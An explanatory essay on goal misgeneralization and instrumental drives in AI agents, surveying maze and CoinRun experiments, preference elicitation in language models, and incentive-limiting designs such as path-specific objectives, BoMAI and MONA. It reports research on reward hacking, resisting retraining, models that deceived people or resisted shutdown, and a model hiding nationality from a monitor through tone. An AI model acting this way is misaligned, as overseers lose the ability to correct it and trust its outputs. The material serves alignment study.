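Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), following a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. They trained a neural network in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Training took 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing a few layouts.

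In the new mazes, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detours for the extra keys earned no reward and delayed the reward for the remaining chests. Occasionally the agent even spent the rest of its time trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened.

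The surplus keys were as useless as the ore after the fire at the wire plant, so this experiment tests for a lasting attachment to a means more directly than the Factorio and vending-machine tests do. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it reached keys more often than it opened chests, which made keys an easier target. They connect this with work on limited agents by Singh and colleagues, who had searched for a useful reward. Nobody chose to make the maze agent value keys, however.

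It is less clear that the agent wanted keys the way a miser wants money. Langosco and colleagues inferred its goal from its behavior, and they acknowledge that other goals might also explain their agents' behavior. A simple rule such as "head for anything that looks like a key" would produce much the same behavior without any planning.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to say what such an agent wants. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end anyway. One part of the agent's network chose its actions, and another estimated its future reward. The estimate was highest near the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where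 its estimated reward was highest.

### How much variety prevents it

Training an agent in more varied conditions can prevent this kind of mistake. In CoinRun, agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

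Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a new version of the keys-and-chests task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Ordinary training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until about 10% of the mazes had 10 keys. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, putting the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the mazes was enough to stop the mouse from going to the dish instead.

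Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small share of such mazes may not be enough. Suppose the score in each maze runs from 0 to 1, and pursuing keys lowers it in only 1% of the training mazes. On average, a key collector then falls short of the best possible score by at most

0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Real training rarely finds a perfect agent. If it can end with any agent within 0.02 of the best score, it can end with a key collector. That agent falls short of the best score by at most 0.01 in training. If it later works only in mazes where pursuing keys loses it more than half the possible score, its shortfall rises above 0.5. The proof shows that training can end this way, but not how often it will.

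A company might have the same problem if it trained a purchasing agent during a copper shortage. Every ton the agent bought would go straight into wire, so an agent that wanted copper would earn as much reward as one that wanted wire. Nobody would see the difference until copper became plentiful and the agent that wanted copper kept buying it. The company could include simulated gluts in the training, but it would have to think of doing so, and it couldn't use the 10% from the maze experiment to work out how many to include.

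Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find the revealing cases automatically. Their method searches for mazes where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible score, a gap they call regret, and trains the agent on those mazes more often. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization if training can include the revealing mazes and the reward in them is correct.

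In practice, the method depends on knowing the best possible score. One version estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved in each maze. When chests were scarce, the agent seldom did well by luck, so the estimate was too low to reveal the agent's mistakes. On keys and chests, the more advanced of the two training methods tested did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. When a program calculated the true best score instead, the same method worked even if only 1 maze in 100,000 had plentiful keys. For the purchasing agent, somebody would need to know how much wire a company could make without hoarding copper.

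### What a second round of training leaves behind

If developers notice an unwanted attachment, they can train the agent again on something else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that some of the old attachment may survive. They trained 12 agents to walk through mazes to an object of a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each on a second object. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

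The researchers tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects, including some with shapes or a color that no agent had seen in training. Nothing in the training rewarded a preference between two objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the other pairs, a simple ranking based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often.

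After the second stage, agents still favored the shape and color of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would value rings less than one whose first goal wasn't red.

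These agents pursued colored shapes, not resources, so their behavior only suggests how an AI might come to value copper. But many tasks an AI might train on require the same resources. An agent that learned to get copper for wire and then for pipes might end up wanting copper more than pipes.

### The miser and the retired sailor

People also seem to turn means into ends. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since it was valuable only for what it could buy. But people associate money so closely with what it buys that many come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money can keep growing while the desire to spend it fades.

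In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport called this kind of change "functional autonomy", meaning that a motive outlasts the need it once served. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living, came to love it, and still longs for it now that he is a rich banker. A skeptic might answer that the sea is still a means to something else the banker wants, such as the company of old friends.

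Allport's sailor is a puzzle partly because people keep learning, so his longing for the sea might have faded once he no longer earned his living there. The key collector is easier to explain because its network didn't change during the test, so it couldn't learn that the extra keys were worthless. An AI system that stops learning when its developers release it could likewise keep an attachment because nothing removes it.

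The psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley offered a different account of the miser in *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006). On the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. On the drug theory, money also acts on motives that evolved for other purposes, somewhat as nicotine acts on the brain without benefiting the body. Lea and Webley argue that the tool theory can't explain some behavior, such as people's attachment to familiar coins and notes. They suggest that money acts on human instincts for exchanging favors and playing with objects.

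If they are right, the love of money depends on instincts as well as on a history of buying things with it. The maze agent never had those instincts, so misers would be weaker evidence about what training alone will do. A language model doesn't have them either, but it has been trained on a great deal of writing by people who do.

### Concepts that come with the text

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that today's models start out much closer to human ways of thinking than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Models first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand an idea without caring about it. But he thinks human concepts are more likely to shape what a model wants if the model already has them when later training starts rewarding it. He contrasts this with evolution, which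 couldn't make people want to pass on their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept.

A model might learn human attitudes to land, ownership and money from text in the same way. It reads about families who won't sell a farm at any price, countries that fight over a strip of desert, and people who feel safer with every dollar they save. It also reads the story of King Midas and economics textbooks that explain money purely as a means of exchange. So it learns several attitudes to property, and which of them affects its behavior may depend on what earns a reward later. If developers trained a model on many business simulations and scored it by its bank balance, acting on the human wish to be rich would tend to score well.

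Carlsmith's argument also gives a reason to expect that language models will less often come to want a means for itself. The maze agent began with no idea what a chest was, so training could easily teach it to value keys instead. A language model that reads "open as many chests as you can" already understands the goal and may learn to pursue it directly. Some models have deceived people or resisted shutdown. Carlsmith thinks that a drive for power or survival that began as a means and became intrinsic is only one possible explanation for some of these cases. In most of them, he thinks, the models were pursuing a goal that people can recognize, such as finishing the task.

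In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, on something like the keys task. They gave it a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves that didn't lead efficiently to the goal, 75% took it toward the key.

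In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference would presumably do so in about half. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

This is a mild bias in a single model, and it may not involve wanting keys. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the model may have picked up the key in case it proved useful. Even so, the model understood the task, and a useless object still affected what it did.

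A small bias can matter more over a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, warns that a slight difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Developers can train another model to check each step of an agent's reasoning, but this has helped mainly with mathematics. The review points out that these results don't show that such checks can catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Each copper order could look sensible even if the agent was buying far more than its project needed.

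### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what language models value by giving them choices. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and used the answers to give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The model's chance of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

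P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which here turns the difference into a probability. For example, if a copper mine has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the mine about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

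Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which an earlier state could lead to several later ones with different probabilities. If a model values the earlier state as a means, the utility it assigns to that state should depend on where the state leads, like the value of ore in the earlier chain. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that those models value intermediate states as means.

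A good fit doesn't rule out some liking for the means as well. Suppose a model gives having wire a utility of 10 and having no wire 0, and believes that ore has an 80% chance of becoming wire. As a means, ore should have a utility of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the model gives ore a utility of 8.5, the fit is still close, but the extra 0.5 could be random variation or a small liking for ore itself. Adding the fire at the wire plant to the scenario would help to show which. If the utility of ore then settled at 0.5 rather than falling to 0, that would suggest a liking.

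The method has other weaknesses. The models couldn't answer "no preference", so even a model with no settled views would end up with a utility for every outcome. Asking each question in both orders helps, since a model that always answered A would come out as indifferent, but it can't show why a model prefers one outcome to another. The questions also measure stated preferences, which may differ from what models do when they have money to spend.

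The models might also be answering as a person would. Mazeika and colleagues think the consistency of the answers shows that models do more than repeat biases from their training. But a model that imitated one sensible person well would also give consistent answers. If it answered that it would rather have land than shares, it might only be predicting what that person would say.

### Whether an agent would correct the attachment

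Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did. They imagine an AI that wants computer code to use memory elegantly because this once helped it toward a goal it has since outgrown. Their main argument still holds if this happens, but it becomes more likely that some AI systems will want copper for its own sake.

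A capable agent might notice such an attachment and get rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI that started with a drive to explore might replace it with a calculation of when exploring is worthwhile. An agent that kept collecting useless keys could likewise realize it was wasting time.

Whether it would want to stop depends on what it now values. The same page describes an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. The AI could foresee that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back, but it would still refuse because there would be fewer cubes. Similarly, an agent that had come to want keys for their own sake would judge a proposal to remove that desire by how many keys it would lose.

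Suppose the maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and opening a chest is worth 1 to an agent. The agent has time either to collect all 10 keys and open 2 chests, or to collect 3 keys and open all 3 chests.

| Plan | Score if a key is worth 0 | Score if a key is worth 0.1 | Score if a key is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 10 keys, open 2 chests | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Collect 3 keys, open 3 chests | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

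If keys are worth nothing to the agent and it collects them only out of habit, it gains by breaking the habit. If each key is worth 0.1 to the agent, it still gains by collecting only 3, but it will pick up extra keys whenever it has time to spare. At 0.2, collecting all 10 isn't a mistake by the agent's own standard. If its developers offered to retrain it to care only about chests, it would expect its score by that standard to fall from 4.0 to 3.6 in this maze, so it would have a reason to resist.

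More intelligence would help the agent find the better plan in each column, but not choose between the columns. Some misers do give up their love of money, usually because it conflicts with something they care about more, such as their family or the kind of person they want to be. Similarly, an AI that cared most about doing what its developers intended might want them to remove its liking for keys, even if it scored higher with that liking.

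Developers can retrain an agent instead of waiting for it to correct itself. The maze agents couldn't understand that anyone was retraining them, let alone resist, and an early language model may be nearly as easy to change. But Brown and Young's agents kept some of their first preferences without trying to protect them. Developers would therefore need to test a retrained agent in conditions where the resource has become useless, preferably before the agent is capable enough to know what the test is for.

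## How a system can be shaped to neglect parts of the world

Developers who worry that an AI will come to want land for its own sake might try to build one that doesn't care about land. Not caring about land can mean at least four things, and whether the AI digs up a field depends on which of them the developers achieve.

### Four ways of not caring about a field

Suppose an agent runs a wire plant beside a barley field with copper ore under it. The agent can make 10 tons of wire a month from ore it buys, or 12 tons if it digs up the field.

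An agent indifferent to the field's state scores 12 for digging and 10 for buying, so it digs. This is a simple example of what Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved about indifferent agents.

Another agent might actively want to leave the field alone. If its utility function subtracts 5 when the field changes, digging scores only 7, so the agent buys its ore instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also showed that a large enough gain would outweigh such a penalty. What the agent does also depends on which changes its utility function penalizes. If the penalty applies no matter who changes the field, the agent has a reason to stop the farmer from harvesting the barley. If it applies only to changes the agent makes itself, the agent will let the farmer work, but it will also do nothing if the field catches fire.

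A goal limited in time or place protects a barley field only if using the field can't help achieve the goal within those limits. An agent that cares only about how much copper wire it makes this month won't dig up the field for a pit that takes three months to open, and Drexler's bounded tasks rely partly on limits like this. But the same agent would park its trucks on the barley today if that saved an hour. Limits on place can be even weaker. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about one small volume of space but has reason to bring in matter from outside it.

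Finally, the agent's world-model, its picture of what exists and what its actions lead to, may leave out the ore. The agent then expects digging to yield nothing, so it doesn't dig. If its world-model leaves out the barley too, it may dump waste on the barley without knowing that it has destroyed anything.

### Tracing a path through the field

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check whether an agent could gain by using something as a means. The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point stands for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility, and the rest for facts about the world.

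In the diagram of the wire plant, an arrow runs from the decision to the condition of the field, because the agent can dig there. The path continues from the field to the supply of ore, then to the wire, and then to the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a thing if and only if a path runs from the decision through that thing to the utility.

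We can add rain, which slows the digging, and skylarks, which nest in the barley. The agent would make more wire if it could stop the rain, but no arrow runs from its decision to the rain, so it has no incentive of this kind. Digging drives the skylarks away, but no arrow runs from the skylarks to the wire, so the agent has no incentive to control them either. Its best plan destroys their nests, but the definition excludes such side effects by design.

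To define the incentive exactly, let *U* be the agent's utility under an optimal policy. Let *U* with the subscript *X_d* be its utility if the thing *X* were as some decision *d* would have made it, while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy and some *d*,

E[*U*_{X_d}] ≠ E[*U*]

where both averages take account of what the agent knows when it decides. Here the optimal policy is to dig, which gives 12 tons. Suppose the agent sends its workers to dig but the field somehow stays as it was. The workers find no ore and lose time they could have spent in the plant, and output falls to 9 tons. Since 9 isn't 12, the agent has an incentive to control the field. Putting the skylarks back makes no difference to the 12 tons.

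One half of the proof is that if the decision can't affect *X*, changing the decision leaves *X* as it was, and if *X* can't affect the utility, changing *X* leaves the utility as it was. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a path exists, some set of numbers would make it matter. A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but with the actual numbers, digging may gain nothing. The method also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, and it requires designers to know the arrows. If they forgot that the agent could sell the barley, they would miss a path.

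This check can't distinguish a means from an end. If an agent loved fields, the diagram would have an arrow directly from the field to the agent's utility, and it would also show an incentive to control the field. An incentive also doesn't prove that the agent is aiming at anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates an agent's intentions, which depend on why it chose its policy, from these incentives, which depend on whether an optimal policy would gain or lose by controlling the thing. A poorly trained agent could therefore have an incentive to dig without ever considering it.

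### Scoring the agent as if the field had stayed the same

Designers can remove a system's incentive to change something by making its reward no longer depend on that thing. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can get more reward by changing users' opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict. If designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, changing those opinions does not increase its reward.

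*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a general method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent took it. They then score every plan as if that part had developed in the default way, whatever the plan would really do to it.

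The table applies this to the field, where the default is that the soil and barley stay as they are. It adds a third plan, in which the agent buys ore and drives its trucks across the barley to save time.

| Plan | Wire actually made | Wire counted in training | What happens to the barley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ore, use the road | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Dig up the field | 12 | 9 | The agent digs it up |
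| Buy ore, drive across the field | 11 | 11 | The trucks crush it |

An ordinary agent digs up the ore, but an agent with the path-specific objective gains nothing from digging, because its score is calculated as if the ore stayed buried. It has no incentive to change the field, but it still drives across it and ruins the barley, because the shortcut works just as well whether or not the crop survives.

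Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge this weakness. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do much harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. A barley field next to a busy factory isn't very stable in this sense, because the factory's work could easily damage it by accident.

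In one of two simulations used to test the method, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way and earns 1, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path.

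They also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. When it pushed the person in by accident, it then chose the short way. It earned 1.43 on average. So this objective differs from wanting to keep things as they are. The wire-making agent wouldn't dig up the field for ore, but if a flood washed the soil away, it would collect the exposed ore.

The other simulation modeled a recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% added training time. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

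How much usefulness the agent loses under this method depends on how much it could have gained through the forbidden path. The loss was 9 of the 10 points in the ice cream test and almost nothing in the recommender. The method also assumes that designers can estimate what would have happened to the delicate part by default. When the agent acts over more than one step, real-world experiments generally can't reveal the exact effect the method requires, so designers have to rely on simulations or approximations.

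### An agent in a sealed room

A different approach is to limit the agent's goal so tightly that nothing in the outside world can help achieve it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They presented an earlier version in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019).

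BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, BoMAI gets 0 for every step left in the episode before the door opens. BoMAI chooses its actions only to earn reward in the current episode.

Suppose the operator asks for a better way to make wire. BoMAI could try to talk the operator into buying a copper mine afterward, but the episode would end before the operator reached the mine, and its rewards could no longer grow. Unlike Bostrom's agent, BoMAI can't get anything from outside in time to use it. Its decisions can affect the outside world, but those effects can't change the current episode's rewards.

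BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns its world-model from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out that its rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, which somebody could change later. The agent might come to believe that its real reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that held it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that alters the memory.

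Their answer is to start the agent with a strong preference for world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by a number β between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the mistaken model needs 3 more units than the correct one but is otherwise equally simple. The mistaken model then starts out 0.1³ = 0.001 times as probable as the correct one. That ratio stays the same as long as both models fit the agent's experience equally well.

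Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory. As preliminary evidence for this assumption, they found that across ten standard simulated tasks, good agents tended to need larger neural networks for larger environments. The smallest network that did well had 20 units in its widest layer for one task with 2 variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. They don't claim that this evidence is conclusive. They also have only an informal argument about the period before the agent settles: long before it knows enough to make plans for the outside world, it should learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

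Making BoMAI safe in this way also makes it much less useful. It can advise on a wire plant but can't run one. Its room needs several sealed layers with near-vacuums between them, which Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford. Because the operator decides the reward, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides its exploration. However, it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it, so no computer could run it as described.

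BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, including any damage there. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might threaten outside harm to get a high reward. They answer that it could act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by leaving and doing nothing. But an operator who leaves with BoMAI's plan for cheap wire may well act on it, and BoMAI had no reason to design the plan to avoid damaging anyone's barley.

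### Rewarding only the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way of limiting foresight that works with existing training methods. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions according to

reward now + expected reward later

whereas MONA trains it to choose them according to

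reward now + the overseer's approval now.

The overseer may be a person, a model or a written rule. It approves an action based on the action's expected usefulness, without information about its results.

Suppose buying the barley field costs the agent 1 now and brings it 5 later, because it can then overcharge everyone else who needs the ore. Ordinary training favors buying, which is worth −1 + 5 = 4. If the overseer sees no good reason for the purchase and gives it 0, the purchase scores −1 under MONA, and the agent learns not to buy. But if the overseer thinks the plant needs room to expand and gives the purchase 3, it scores 2, and the agent buys. So MONA removes the reward for plans to use land that only make sense to the agent, without making the agent neglect land.

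Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' path criterion to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for example by misleading the overseer about why it wants the field.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tested MONA on three tasks in which an early step could set up a later cheat. Two of the tasks involved training Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it earned less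 reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Each method had ten training runs.

In the other language task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor missed this almost entirely, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on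 an application made little difference to its decisions.

In the last task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would see the box and end the episode. Each box added 1 to the reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but they still found planning distances at which it did the job without cheating.

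The source of the approval mattered a great deal. One version of the loan task based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who approved land purchases by checking which ones later raised profits would bring back the incentive in the same way.

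MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. MONA therefore depends on dividing the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and buying a whole valley in one order might be too large a step. MONA also removes only the incentive that this training would create, so a model that had come to like land in some other way might still act on that liking.

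MONA can make a system less useful by leading it to miss good plans that its overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think MONA probably couldn't have taught it that move. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. The experiments involved tests, loans and boxes, so they provide only indirect evidence about an agent that might accumulate land over many steps.

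### Neglect that nobody planned

An agent might also neglect land because land was never useful in its training. This is most plausible for an agent that learns from scratch in a narrow simulation, like the one that practiced only where odd patches of dirt were empty. It is less plausible for a language model, which was trained on text about mines, farms and property even if it has never practiced managing them.

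An agent that neglects something out of ignorance can stay ignorant for a while. Suppose the wire-making agent thinks there is a 1% chance of ore under the field, a find is worth 100, and a test pit costs 5. The expected gain from digging is only 1, so the agent doesn't dig and doesn't learn from its own experience that the ore is there.

One document could change that. Suppose the agent reads a geologist's report that the field looks promising, and such reports appear for 90% of fields with ore and 5% of fields without it. The chance of ore is now

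(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

and the test pit is worth about 15 − 5 = 10. The agent digs, though its goal hasn't changed. A language model wouldn't even need retraining, because it can use a report that it reads in the middle of a task. An agent that runs on fixed habits might go on ignoring the field, much as the agent in the maze went on collecting useless keys.

BoMAI's neglect of the world outside its room should survive learning better because it rests on a true belief. Nothing outside can raise its current reward, as long as nobody can alter that reward later, and this should become clearer to BoMAI as it understands its situation more accurately. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to work out that the outside world exists, and their design doesn't depend on hiding it.

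An agent trained with path-specific objectives or MONA can also know that the field contains ore. But the company that owned it would see that it made 10 or 11 tons of wire while a competitor's agent made 12. If the company then trained it further on actual output, the training would reward digging again, and the agent would already know where to dig.

Developers could try to keep the agent ignorant of land by removing everything about it from the training data. That would make it harder for the agent to plan a mine, but also harder for it to avoid doing damage, because an agent that doesn't know what barley is has no reason to send its trucks around a field of it.
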